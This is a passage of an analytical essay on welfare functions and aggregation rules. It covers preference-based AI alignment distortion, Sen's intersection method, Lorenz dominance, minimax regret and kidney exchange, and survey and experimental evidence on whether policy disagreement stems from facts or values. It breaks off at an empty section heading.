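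Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad this can get. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average a method actually achieves, in the worst case. They write β for how reliably people choose what they prefer. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

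for some populations, however many people take part. At β = 1 this is 1.08. At β = 5, when somebody choosing between the best and worst possible answers gets it right 99 per cent of the time, it is 2.5. More reliable choices make the problem worse because they reveal less about intensity.

Nash learning achieves this minimum. It uses Nash's theory of games, rather than his theory of bargaining, to find a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote. In the colour example it picks blue. Gölz and colleagues found that standard training has at least about twice the minimum distortion when β is large. When the trained model must also stay close to the original, as it usually must in practice, the distortion from standard training can grow exponentially with β.

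In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential losses to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the original model tends to give. They proved that without this mismatch, a version of standard training that caps the fitted scores comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. Standard training therefore looks like a reasonable way to raise average utility, provided developers collect comparisons of answers the original model tends to give. But average utility is the sum voter's objective, and these results rely on putting everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, so they don't show whether the training is fair by a minimum voter's standard.

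To maximise anything other than the average, developers need to know who expressed which preferences. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example with two equally large parties and three answers. One party scores the answers 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. If a developer pools their comparisons, every pair comes out at 50-50 and the middle answer looks no better than the others. If the developer learns each party's scores separately, the middle answer has the highest product and the highest minimum, while the sum is 1 for all three.

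Zhong and colleagues prove how close their method gets to the best policy under each of these objectives, given enough data. But the product depends on where each party's zero is, and comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Suppose one answer gives the parties scores of 1 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.5 each. The products are 0.2 and 0.25, so the second answer wins. Adding 1 to every score changes nobody's comparisons, but the products become 2.4 and 2.25, so the first answer wins. With a large enough constant, the product always agrees with the sum unless the sums are tied, so this technical setting can turn one welfare function into another.

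Personalised systems can sometimes avoid the conflict by giving people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method designed to do well for every group in a set of overlapping groups. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the best single choice would have been 8 per cent better than the method's result and 28 per cent better than Nash learning's. Giving people different answers works well for coffee and for many conversations with a chatbot. But a country can't give each citizen a different income distribution, so people who want to maximise the sum and people who want to maximise the minimum would still have to share one.

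### Who chooses the rule

The main objection is that the aggregation rule is as open to dispute as the welfare functions. People who disagree about the rule need a further rule to settle that, and so on, which is Manski's regress. This disagreement doesn't affect the choice while B is available, because all three rules select it. Without B, the minimum voter will favour majority comparison, which gives C, and the sum voter will favour Nash bargaining, which gives A.

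Applying the rules to themselves doesn't settle which one to use. Suppose the three voters take a majority vote on whether to use majority comparison or Nash bargaining. The product and minimum voters both prefer C to A, so they choose majority comparison. Now suppose the three bargain over the choice, with D as the fallback. The sum voter prefers D to C and so refuses majority comparison. All three prefer A to D, so they agree on Nash bargaining. Under either rule the voters choose the rule they are already using, so the outcome depends on which one they start with.

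Experiments by Stastny and colleagues show that AI agents can do badly when nobody settles which welfare function they should follow. In the simplest game, two agents each choose between two actions. If both choose the first, they get 4 and 1. If both choose the second, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. The first outcome has the higher sum and the second has the higher minimum. Tossing a coin between the two gives the agents 3 and 1.5 on average, which has the highest product. Maximising the sum, the minimum and the product are all respectable ideas of fairness, but agents trained to follow different ones can choose different actions and get nothing.

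The researchers trained agents separately, in repeated versions of this game and in a more complicated coin-collecting game, and then paired them. Agents trained on the same welfare function did slightly worse with each other than with their training partners, while agents trained on different functions did much worse. In the coin game, some agents punished partners that were following a different impartial welfare function, treating them as cheats.

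Agents that could accept several welfare functions, and switch when they noticed their partner using a different one, did much better. In the simple game, they failed to coordinate only when they had no acceptable function in common. But this flexibility gives an advantage to less flexible partners. If one agent accepts either the sum or a function that penalises inequality, and its partner accepts only the second, they always end up using the second. These agents could not discuss the problem or vote on it, so the experiments model rival states or companies better than they model citizens who share a legislature.

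One reply to the regress is that people may agree more easily on rules than on outcomes. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1962 that someone choosing a constitution doesn't know which side they will be on in most future disputes, and so has reason to choose a rule that is fair to both. This is persuasive for conflicts of interest, since a rich person may have poor grandchildren, but less so for conflicts of value. A committed minimum voter expects to be one in every future dispute and can often work out which rules will help. Even so, this voter doesn't know what the options will be, and a rule that gives C today might give something much worse next year.

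Another idea is to infer the rule from what a group already does. *Public policy recommendation by optimizing an unknown social welfare function* describes a plan to ask Pittsburgh residents about energy policies, see how they vote as a group, and find the welfare function that best fits both. That would avoid an argument about theory but would copy any unfairness in how the group votes now.

The more convincing reply is that a legislature can stop the regress by making a decision. Every legislature already uses a voting rule that its current members didn't unanimously choose, and most members accept the results anyway. A legislature could adopt an aggregation rule in the same way, along with a scale for people's scores and a procedure for adding options to the list. The sum voter could still say that Nash bargaining would have been fairer, and there may be no neutral way to prove otherwise.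 The combined objective would then be an enacted proxy, and people's acceptance of it would depend more on the legislature's authority than on the mathematics.

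## The case for acting only where rival functions agree

Legislators who can't agree on an aggregation rule may still have welfare functions that rank many options the same way. Chen and Hooker recommend picking one welfare function to suit each application and optimising it. Amartya Sen suggested an intersection method that allows for several. It ranks one option above another only if every admissible welfare function does, and otherwise leaves the pair unranked.

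### Sen's intersection method

In 1970 Sen illustrated the idea with Nero, who according to legend played the fiddle while Rome burned. Nobody can compare Nero's enjoyment exactly with the other Romans' suffering. But suppose that, on some rough scale, Nero gained 50 and a thousand Romans lost 10 each. Total welfare then fell unless a gain to Nero counts at least 200 times as much as the same gain to anyone else. People who disagree about the weight but all put it below 200 can agree that the fire made things worse.

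The method can't produce cycles, because if every function ranks x above y and y above z, every function also ranks x above z. Adding or removing an option doesn't change how the other pairs are ranked, and neither does multiplying one person's scores by ten, so the method avoids most of the problems with averaging. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because the method doesn't require a complete ranking. The drawback is that a pair goes unranked if even one admissible function disagrees with the others about it.

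### Comparing running totals

Nobody can check infinitely many welfare functions one at a time. For incomes, the generalised Lorenz test replaces all that checking with a little addition. The economist Anthony Atkinson worked out the version for distributions with equal totals in 1970, and Anthony Shorrocks extended it to unequal totals in 1983. The planner adds up incomes from the poorest group upwards and compares the running totals:

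| Option | Poorest group | Poorest two groups | All three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 42 | 132 |
| B | 20 | 54 | 114 |
| C | 25 | 55 | 100 |
| D (status quo) | 11 | 39 | 109 |

If one option's running totals are at least as high as another's at every point, the first ranks at least as high as the second under every function that treats people interchangeably and favours more income and less inequality. A and B both have higher totals than D at every point, so the sum voter, the product voter and the minimum voter all rank them above D.

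The move from D to B shows why the test works. Transferring 9 from Group 3 to Group 1 and 1 from Group 3 to Group 2 makes the incomes 20, 29 and 60, and adding 5 to Group 2 then gives B. Anyone who approves of transfers from richer people to poorer ones, and of gains that take nothing from anyone else, has to prefer B to D. The Pareto principle can't rank this pair, because Group 3 loses 10. The test also covers people who disagree about how quickly extra income loses its value, provided they think it does so in the same way for everyone.

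C and D remain unranked, because C gives more to the poorest two groups but 9 less in total. (In the standard family, C overtakes D once inequality aversion passes about 0.4.) A, B and C are also unranked against each other, because in each pair the option with the higher total gives less to the poorest group.

Agreement can also depend on the forecasts. If B left Group 3 with 54, a tenth less than expected, B's total would be 108, and the sum voter would prefer D.

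### When more options end the agreement

*Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (Chang, Khare and Shmoys, 2026) describes a case where the test identifies a single best option. Kidney exchange programmes arrange swaps between patients whose willing donors aren't a suitable match for them. There may be several ways to include the largest possible number of patients, and a programme could choose between them by lottery, giving each patient some chance of a transplant. If each swap involves only two patient-donor pairs, one of these lotteries has running totals at least as high as any other's. The programme can use that lottery without deciding between the minimum, the product and other functions that favour equality.

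Three-way swaps can end this agreement. Suppose pair 2 can swap either with pair 1 or with pairs 3 and 4, but not both. If the three-way swap has probability x and the two-way swap has probability 1 − x, the four patients' chances of a transplant are 1 − x, 1, x and x. The sum is 2 + x, which is highest at x = 1, when patient 1 never gets a transplant. The minimum is highest at x = 1/2 and the product at x = 2/3.

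Banning three-way swaps would restore agreement, but plans would cover far fewer patients. In 25 test groups of 200 pairs, built from a real programme's records, the largest plans covered an average of 35.1 patients with two-way swaps alone and 47.5 when three-way swaps were also allowed. Permitting longer swaps can't lower the best achievable score under any function, because every two-way plan is still available, but it does make it harder to agree on which plan is best.

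Some improvements remain uncontroversial even with longer swaps. Ordinary software returns one of the largest plans, and quirks of the program can determine which patients it includes. Chang and colleagues instead chose among the largest plans by lottery, setting the odds to help the worst-placed patients as much as possible. Patients whom the ordinary software would almost certainly have left out got about a 1-in-5 chance. The number of transplants didn't fall, so a sum voter has no reason to object.

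### Choosing the smallest worst shortfall

When several options remain, somebody still has to choose one. Manski deals with a similar problem that arises from uncertainty about facts. He first discards any option if another does at least as well under every theory the evidence allows and better under at least one. He then considers several ways of choosing among the rest. Maximin picks the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Minimax regret compares each option with the best choice under each theory and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

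Suppose an old treatment cures between 40 and 50 per cent of patients, and a new one cures between 30 and 90 per cent. A planner using maximin picks the old treatment, because its lowest possible cure rate is higher. Under minimax regret, the planner picks the new one, because it could be at most 20 points worse than the old, while the old could be 50 points worse than the new. If the planner can split the patients and uses Manski's formula, 50/(50 + 20), or 71 per cent, of them get the new treatment, which reduces the worst shortfall to 14 points.

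A planner can apply minimax regret to values by replacing the rival theories with rival welfare functions, but the shortfalls then need a common scale. Atkinson's 1970 paper provides one. For each function, he asked what income, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. For the sum this is the average income, for the product it is the cube root of the product (with three groups), and for the minimum it is the lowest income. In thousands, the options fall short of each function's best by:

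| Option | Sum | Product | Minimum | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.5 | 13 | 13 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 10.7 | 2.1 | 0 | 10.7 |
| D (status quo) | 7.7 | 6.6 | 14 | 14 |

B wins, and it still wins if the planner rescales each function to run from 0 to 1. But if a court strikes B down, C wins on the income scale and A wins on the 0-to-1 scale.

As with averaging, a new proposal can change the result. Suppose someone proposes option F, with incomes of 2, 10 and 180. Its average income is 64, which adds 20 to every other option's shortfall under the sum. The worst shortfalls become 20 for A, 26 for B, 30.7 for C and 23 for F, so A now wins.

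DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, applied this rule to the dispute over how much the future should count. They combined seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 per cent a year, with six climate models. For each of the 42 combinations, they worked out the path of emission cuts with the lowest total cost, including damage from warming. They then compared these 42 paths and a policy of doing nothing under every combination. The results supported a rate of 2 per cent, and the chosen policy kept warming below 2°C under most of their assumptions about costs and damage.

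The choice of scale probably influenced this result. DeCanio and colleagues measured shortfalls in discounted money, and a loss of 1 a year for ever is worth 100 at a discount rate of 1 per cent but only about 14 at 7 per cent. The largest shortfalls, which the rule responds to, will therefore tend to appear under low rates. The two kinds of dispute also differ, because evidence may eventually show that a climate model is wrong but won't show that a minimum voter is wrong. This voter therefore has less reason to treat the rule as a sensible hedge.

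### Frontiers and short lists

A planner could instead present the undominated options, often called the frontier, to someone accountable for the choice. In the example, a minister would see A, B and C, and learn that a move from A to B would give Groups 1 and 2 a combined gain of 12 and Group 3 a loss of 30.

In *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) drew a frontier for about 40,000 videos that YouTube had promoted, using data on their popularity and "social health". They found that average quality could rise substantially with almost no loss of engagement. Few people on either side would refuse that trade-off, though they might disagree about how much further to go. Rolf and colleagues also prove that a frontier based on imperfect predictions never lies above the true one, so a minister may be shown worse options than actually exist.

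A frontier can also contain too many options to be useful. *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (Gupta, Moondra and Singh, 2025) gives an example that amounts to two people sharing a fixed cost. Every division is undominated, because one person can pay less only if the other pays more, so the frontier is infinite. But if people disagree only about how to weight each person's cost in a weighted sum, one of the two extreme divisions is always optimal. Those two divisions form what the paper calls a portfolio, a set that contains, for every function in some family, an option within a stated margin of the best.

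Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, build portfolios for the standard family, from the minimum to the sum. They start close to the minimum and compute the best policy there. They then reduce inequality aversion for as long as they can guarantee that this policy achieves, say, 90 per cent of the best possible score. At that point they compute a new best policy, and they repeat the process until they reach the sum. The number of policies grows at most in proportion to

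ln κ / ln(1/a)

where a is the guaranteed share of the best score and κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. Raising the guarantee from 90 to 99 per cent makes this bound about ten times larger, but it doesn't depend on how many people the policy affects.

Kim and colleagues measure scores on the same kind of scale as Atkinson's. On that scale, B achieves at least 80 per cent of the best score for every function in the family, so it is a portfolio by itself. The best portfolio of two is A and C, which guarantees 93 per cent. A minister who asked for a list of two would therefore see both extremes but not the compromise, B. A portfolio contains a good option for each function, but it may not contain one that people with different functions can all accept.

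A wider family of functions can require a much longer list of options. Gupta and colleagues prove a bound on the list's length for the case where people may put any weights on N objectives. The bound grows exponentially with N, and they show that this is unavoidable without further assumptions. For three objectives whose values never differ by more than a factor of two, and a margin of 10 per cent, the bound is about 1.3 million options, although a real problem may need only a few.

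The structure of the problem also matters. *Balancing Notions of Equity* (Gupta, Moondra and Singh, 2023) studies how to share identical jobs among workers of different speeds, under functions that give more weight to heavier workloads. Lower scores are better, and a single schedule's score can exceed the lowest possible by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of workers. A list of schedules whose length grows only with the logarithm of that number includes, for each function, one that scores at most slightly more than four times the lowest possible. *FPT Approximations for Fair Sum of Radii with Outliers* (2026) has a similar result for grouping data points, with a list that comes within a factor of about three of the best score for each function in a very wide family.

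### Impossibility theorems and partial objectives

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues that high-stakes AI systems and rigid bureaucracies shouldn't have complete objectives. The argument relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes.

In rough outline, one of them starts with a population in which everyone has a welfare of 100. Raising them all to 101 and adding a huge number of people at 1 doesn't seem worse, since the original people gain and the new lives are just worth living. If the number of new people is large enough, putting everyone at 2 seems at least as good, because it removes the inequality without making most people worse off. Putting everyone at 3 is better still. But many people believe that some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large,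 whose lives are barely worth living. These four judgements form a circle, so no complete ranking can respect them all.

Eckersley would leave some of the comparisons open. He proves that a partial ordering must leave at least two open, because if only one were, the others would settle it. A system could instead assign a probability to each comparison. In a circle of n steps, it must give at least one comparison a probability of 1/n or more of being wrong, which is 1 in 4 here. When a system has no clear answer, it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a better option, and Eckersley grants that none of these is ideal. He also conjectures that powerful AI systems with uncertain objectives would be less likely to disempower people who might get in their way.

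The theorems are a good reason to distrust complete objectives for decisions that affect who will exist. They are a weaker reason in the four-option example, where the population is fixed and the sum, the product and the minimum each rank all the options without contradiction. Leaving a comparison open also fails to respect the judgement of people who are sure of the answer. Someone certain that adding worthwhile lives can't make things worse will be dissatisfied with a system that treats this as an open question.

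### How often the choice of function matters

Nobody seems to have counted how often rival welfare functions pick the same option in real public decisions, but several studies give some idea of how much is at stake. Kim and colleagues tested their method on calls from health workers to mothers in India, aid after a simulated disaster, and a simulated taxi service. Under every function, the first single policy they tried achieved at least 92 per cent of the best score for the health calls, 71 per cent for disaster aid and 66 per cent for the taxi service. A different search found a single policy that reached 88 per cent for disaster aid, so the conflict there was smaller than it first appeared. With three policies to choose from, the figures rose to 98, 94 and 97 per cent, and no portfolio in the tests needed more than ten policies.

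*Participatory Budgeting* (2023) compares voting rules for elections in which residents choose local projects for a city to fund. One rule aims at high total utility, and another, the Method of Equal Shares, gives each voter control of an equal part of the budget. The first rule produced higher average utility, by at most 13 per cent (in Warsaw's citywide votes), but Equal Shares did better on the other measures. This is only indirect evidence, because neither rule maximises a welfare function exactly.

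Similar totals can hide large differences between groups. Gupta and colleagues looked for places to add ten pharmacies to the 206 that three large chains already had in Mississippi. Every plan in their portfolio cut the number of "medical deserts", poor areas far from any of these pharmacies, from 348 to between 297 and 305. By that measure, the plans are almost equally good. But in one congressional district, the plan that minimises the groups' total distance would cut poor rural residents' average travel distance by 14 per cent, while the plan that minimises the largest group distance would cut it by less than 1 per cent.

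### Whether the method favours the status quo

If a change must be an improvement under every admissible function, a country at D can move to A or B, but then it can never leave. Whoever makes the first proposal could therefore decide the outcome. A country that starts at C can't move at all.

Sen replied that leaving two options unranked favours neither. He used the story of Buridan's donkey, which starves between two haystacks because it can't tell which is better. The donkey had good reason to eat from either haystack and no reason to starve. In the example, a planner has no excuse for staying at D when A and B are available, and could choose any of the other three options by a vote or even by lot. The status quo has an advantage because of the rule that changes need unanimous approval, and a legislature could adopt the partial ordering without that rule.

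It would then need some other protection. Suppose ministers may move between any two unranked options. One minister could move from B to C, and the next from C to D, leaving the country with D even though every function ranks it below B. To prevent this, each minister would have to check a proposal against all the available options, including those that earlier ministers gave up.

### Who decides which functions are admissible

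A legislature can change how many pairs of options the method ranks by changing the list of admissible functions. Suppose it admits a function that adds up incomes but counts Group 3's twice. B no longer beats D, because Group 3's loss of 10 counts as 20, more than the other groups' combined gain of 15. Suppose it also admits a function that ranks options only by the gap between the richest and poorest groups, with smaller gaps ranked higher. The gap is 59 under D and 78 under A, so A no longer beats D either, even though every group earns more under A. With both functions admitted, the method can't rank any pair.

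Narrowing the list has the opposite effect. If the legislature admits only levels of inequality aversion between 0.7 and 1.9, every admissible function ranks B first. A member who favours 0.8 and another who favours 1.7 can then both support B without settling their disagreement, which is an advantage over having to enact one number. But the survey estimates that Layard and Oparina collected differ so much that A is best under some and C under others.

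The legislature would therefore have to exclude some views that many citizens hold, and its members would know which policies each exclusion favoured. Raising the upper limit from 1.9 to 2 is enough to make C a contender again. A minimum voter whose function the legislature had excluded would have little reason to call the choice of B an agreement.

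## Whether political disagreement is about facts or values

Excluding some citizens' welfare functions matters less if few political disputes depend on them. If people mostly disagree about what policies will do, better forecasts could settle many disputes, and a rough proxy would often be good enough to judge the results. If they mostly disagree about ends, as Berlin supposed, forecasts will settle little, and people will have most of the same dispute over which proxy to use. Economists have tried to find out which view is closer to the truth by surveying one another, running experiments and correcting people's beliefs.

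### Friedman's claim

The economist Milton Friedman argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1966, first published in 1953) that disinterested citizens disagree about economic policy mainly because they make different predictions, and that progress in economics could in principle remove those differences. He thought that differences in basic values were less common, and that "men can ultimately only fight" about them.

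Friedman's main example was the minimum wage. He wrote that both sides want everyone to earn a living wage. Supporters predict that a legal minimum reduces poverty by raising pay, while opponents predict that it increases poverty by putting people out of work. Friedman said much the same about trade unions, tariffs and price controls. He also traced much of the argument between socialism and private enterprise to different predictions about economies of scale.

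Friedman's claim leaves out anyone with a personal stake in the result, and people with quite different welfare functions can support "a living wage for all" because the phrase is vague. Someone who cares about total income and someone who cares only about the worst off can both want less poverty but accept very different numbers of lost jobs to achieve it. Friedman did present the claim as an empirical judgement that evidence could overturn.

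### What economists' policy views depend on

Economists are a good group on which to test Friedman's argument, because they know the evidence that it implies should influence them. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, surveyed specialists at 40 leading American research universities in the summer of 1996. They received replies from 65 labour economists (a response rate of 39 per cent) and 69 public economists (66 per cent), who study taxes and government spending.

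Each economist marked their support for six or seven policies in their own field on a line from "strongly oppose" (0) to "strongly favor" (100). They also estimated relevant quantities, such as how much a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage would change teenage employment, and gave 95 per cent confidence intervals for many of these estimates. They then answered four more questions about values, such as whether policy should give more weight to equity or to efficiency.

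On a typical proposal, the standard deviation of the marks was about 29 points, the same as if the economists had marked the line at random. Their policy positions were more closely related to their values than to their estimates. The median correlation (ignoring sign, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one) between a policy position and an answer about values was 0.53 for labour economists and 0.35 for public economists. The median correlation between a policy position and an estimate was 0.18 and 0.13 respectively. It was about the same, 0.19 and 0.15, for estimates that economic theory connects to the policy.

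Fuchs and colleagues then combined the four answers about values into one left–right score. They calculated how much of the variation in support for each policy they could predict from that score, from the relevant estimates, and from both together. Six of the thirteen results were:

| Proposal | Values alone | Estimates alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 51% | 3% | 51% |
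| Raise welfare payments to poor families (labour economists) | 47% | 4% | 51% |
| Raise the petrol tax | 21% | 1% | 23% |
| End a federal affirmative action programme | 28% | 20% | 36% |
| Expand tax-favoured retirement accounts | 19% | 18% | 31% |
| Fund schools more from state budgets | 11% | 24% | 27% |

The minimum wage, Friedman's own example, is the clearest case against him. Economists who scored ten points further left showed about ten points more support for raising it. Among economists with the same values, those who expected a 10 per cent rise to eliminate 3 per cent of teenage jobs supported an increase almost as much as those who expected no job losses. School funding is the clearest exception, because a single estimate of how much state funding would change test scores predicted economists' positions better than their values did.

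Hanson discusses an earlier version of these results in *On Policy, Fact Experts Ignore Facts*. He writes that he begins his health economics course each year with data "assuring students that learning data will not change their health policy opinions". Most economists believe that the facts they study influence their positions, but he concludes that values apparently determine most policy opinions "almost entirely". He says this makes him ashamed to be human, since the facts are obviously relevant. The economist Bryan Caplan suggested that learning facts might change policy opinions indirectly, by changing people's values. Hanson thought this a slim hope, but wanted to check it against data on how opinions change over time.

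"Almost entirely" is too strong, because values and estimates together left between about half and nine-tenths of the variation unexplained across the thirteen proposals. The order of the questions also affected the answers in one case. The half of the labour economists who answered the questions about quantities first were less likely to support higher welfare payments, perhaps because they had just been thinking about how pay affects people's willingness to work.

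If Hanson is right, the vote on GDP+ would have to settle most of what people now disagree about, which is awkward for futarchy. Futarchy could still use facts that people ignore, because market prices would decide policy whether or not anyone found them persuasive.

The economists may have understood the questions about quantities in different ways, which would weaken any link with policy. This would explain the whole difference between 0.18 and 0.53 only if nearly nine-tenths of the variation in a typical estimate were noise. For one estimate, of how men's working hours respond to pay, Fuchs and colleagues calculated that different readings of the question would account for less than a fifth of the variation.

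A better objection is that the researchers asked about too few facts. They asked about teenage jobs but not about what a higher minimum wage does to prices, adults' incomes or children's health. An economist could oppose the policy because of a prediction the researchers never recorded.

### Where experts agree

Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, found much less disagreement. They studied a panel of about 40 prominent economists, assembled by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, who had responded to 80 statements on economic questions. Only 6 per cent of the responses opposed the consensus, and on 32 of the statements nobody opposed it. (Gordon and Dahl didn't count "uncertain" as opposition. By a stricter measure, 30 per cent of the responses differed from the most common one.)

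Agreement was greater where economists had done more research. Panel members were 8 percentage points less likely to reject the consensus, and 25 points less likely to be uncertain, on statements with a large academic literature than on statements with none. They were most divided over whether fracking would significantly increase American exports, on which there was little research at the time.

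Gordon and Dahl also looked for liberal and conservative camps among economists. They took the statements most likely to divide people over distribution or market failure and identified the response to each that fitted "Chicago price theory", which is generally sceptical of government intervention. If there were camps, some economists would have consistently given that response and others would have consistently rejected it. The pattern of responses was no different from what chance would produce.

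The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because many of the panel's statements were about consequences, while Fuchs and colleagues asked what the government should do. Fuchs had earlier surveyed 50 leading health economists on both kinds of question. Their average disagreement was equivalent to an 88–12 split on what determines health and health spending, but a 77–23 split on policy.

Unions are another example. The economist H. Gregg Lewis spent many years reconciling studies of how much unions raise their members' pay, and by 1996 the middle half of labour economists' estimates ran only from 10 to 15 per cent. But when Fuchs and colleagues asked whether the law should make it easier to form a union, the middle half of the marks ran from 24 to 65. Gordon and Dahl's results support Friedman's hope that research can bring predictions closer together. They are weaker evidence that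 policy disputes will end once predictions agree, although the absence of camps does support his view.

### Dividing money with a stranger

When asked about their values, people can claim to hold values they don't act on. In *Distributional Preferences and Political Behavior*, Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2016) had 1,002 members of an American survey panel divide real money between themselves and an anonymous stranger. Each person made 50 choices about how to divide tokens worth 50 cents each, and a computer picked one of those choices at random to pay out.

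The cost of giving varied between choices. Suppose a person has 60 tokens. In one choice, the stranger receives every token the person gives up. In another, the stranger receives one token for every two given up. Someone who always equalises will split the tokens 30 each in the first choice and 20 each in the second, so the share of their budget that they spend on the stranger rises from a half to two-thirds. Someone who maximises the total will give nothing in the second choice, because giving destroys tokens. In general, people who spend a larger share on the stranger as giving becomes more expensive care more about equality, and people who spend a smaller share care more about efficiency.

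Fisman and colleagues fitted each person's choices to the formula

score = (w × own^ρ + (1 − w) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where w is the weight on one's own payoff and ρ (rho) is 1 minus inequality aversion. This separates selfishness from the trade-off between equality and efficiency. The median ρ was −0.18, which means an inequality aversion of about 1.2. That is well above what survey questions about transfers usually imply, and a planner who used it in the four-option example would choose B. But the choices involved at most 50 dollars, so they may be a poor guide to what people want for whole incomes.

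People differed a great deal. Eighty-five participants equalised the payoffs however much this reduced the total, and only two always maximised the total. Age, income, race, education and other characteristics accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in ρ.

Among the 766 participants who had voted for Barack Obama or Mitt Romney in 2012, those who leaned towards efficiency were 6.8 percentage points less likely to have chosen Obama, the candidate more favourable to redistribution, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 13 points. Among 528 Democrats and Republicans, those who leaned towards efficiency were 10.4 points less likely to be Democrats. Selfishness was not significantly related to vote or party.

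These figures compare people with similar characteristics in the same state. Without adjustment for demographics, the link with voting is no longer significant, because poorer and Black participants leaned towards efficiency but tended to vote Democratic. The experiment therefore supports a modest version of the claim that politics is about ends. Inequality aversion seems to influence how people vote, but Obama's and Romney's voters did not have clearly different welfare functions.

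A follow-up, *The distributional preferences of Americans, 2013–2016* (Fisman, Jakiela and colleagues, 2023), also suggests that values can change along with politics. People's choices in 2013 strongly predicted their choices in 2016. But between those years, people who voted for the Democratic candidate in both 2012 and 2016 became more concerned with equality, and people whose household income rose became more selfish. The Democratic voters may have adopted their party's values, or some other experience may have influenced both their values and their votes.

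### Correcting people's beliefs

If people disagree because of mistaken beliefs, correcting the beliefs should change their minds about policy. Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues tested this in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015) by giving randomly chosen Americans information about income inequality, the estate tax, and the relationship between top tax rates and economic growth. About 4,000 people took part in the main experiment, and another 6,000 in follow-ups. The information had a large effect on people's views about inequality but hardly changed their views about top tax rates or benefits for the poor.

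Support for the estate tax, by contrast, more than doubled when people were told how few of those who die leave an estate that pays it, and the effect was still there a month later. Kuziemko and colleagues think this is because people had been extremely misinformed. Many had presumably thought the tax would fall on families like theirs. Friedman was largely right on this question.

They partly attribute the small effects elsewhere to distrust of government. When they prompted people to think badly of the government, support for benefit programmes fell substantially. A person can be troubled by inequality and still oppose a programme because they expect officials to waste the money. That expectation is a prediction, but information about inequality does not correct it.

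Stantcheva (2020), in *Understanding Tax Policy*, showed people instructional videos about income or estate taxes. One explained who gains and who loses, another the effects on efficiency, and a third both, along with the trade-off between them. The first and third increased support for more progressive taxes, while the one about efficiency had no effect. She traced the gap between Democrats and Republicans to different ideas of fairness and views of government, rather than to different beliefs about what taxes do to the economy.

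Stantcheva's results count against Friedman, because the efficiency costs of a tax are the kind of prediction he expected people to argue about. They show less clearly whether the successful videos worked through facts or values. Viewers may have learned more about who pays, or the videos may have made them think about fairness just before they answered.

People can also accept the same fact and draw different conclusions from it. In a five-country experiment reported in 2018, Alberto Alesina, Stantcheva and Edoardo Teso gave people discouraging information about poor children's chances of moving up. Left-wing participants then supported more redistribution, but right-wing participants didn't, possibly because they saw government as part of the problem.

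### Why the evidence is hard to interpret

Values can influence which facts people accept. Friedman warned that experts as well as laymen are tempted to shape their conclusions to fit their moral views. Among the economists in the 1996 survey, values and estimates were correlated more often than chance would explain, though only weakly. Some may have adjusted their estimates to suit their values, and others their values to suit the evidence, but a survey taken at one time can't distinguish the two.

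Stated values may also be summaries of policy views. Someone who believes redistribution does great damage to the economy might say that policy should favour efficiency, even if they care about equality as much as anyone else. Fuchs and colleagues considered this objection but weren't persuaded, pointing out that answers about values correlated more strongly with policy positions than the policy positions did with one another.

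But a summary of the policy positions would also usually correlate with each position more strongly than the positions correlate with each other, just as a student's average mark usually tracks each exam better than any two exams track each other. If the labour economists' answers about values had been just averages of their six policy positions, the correlation with each position would have been about 0.7, higher than the 0.53 the researchers found.

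In another part of the same survey, Fuchs and colleagues asked whether the government should redistribute more, then asked again on the assumption that redistribution would do no economic damage. Support rose by an average of about 12 points among labour economists and 16 points among public economists. Some of the opposition to redistribution that looks like a difference in values therefore comes from a prediction that it would damage the economy.

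Similarly, Fisman and colleagues cite research in which much of the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' views on inequality disappeared when the questions didn't mention government. The usual questions, which do mention it, may measure how people expect a government to behave.

Studying only the policies that people argue about can also bias the results. Politicians once argued about lead in petrol, but hardly anyone defends it now, because people learned that it harms children and nobody wants that. Disputes like this end and drop out of surveys, while disputes about values continue, so researchers may overestimate the role of values. The bias could also go the other way, because issues on which everyone shares the same values drop out too. For example, most countries no longer debate whether children should work in mines, regardless of the effect on output.

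This helps Hanson, whose case for a rough measure depends on many policies that would hurt almost everyone. Such policies could be common even if most arguments on the news are about values. The point doesn't help Friedman much, because he was writing about policies that people still disputed.

A disagreement can depend on both facts and values. Suppose a higher minimum wage would affect 100 workers. Those who keep their jobs would each gain $1,000 a year, and those laid off would each lose $15,000. Two voters predict that three people will be laid off. The first supports the policy because the total gains exceed the total losses by $52,000. The second cares only about whoever ends up worst off, and opposes it. If new evidence showed that nobody would be laid off, both would support it. They would also agree if the second voter came to care about the total instead. Either change would end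 the dispute, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of it is about values.

### A study that could separate the two

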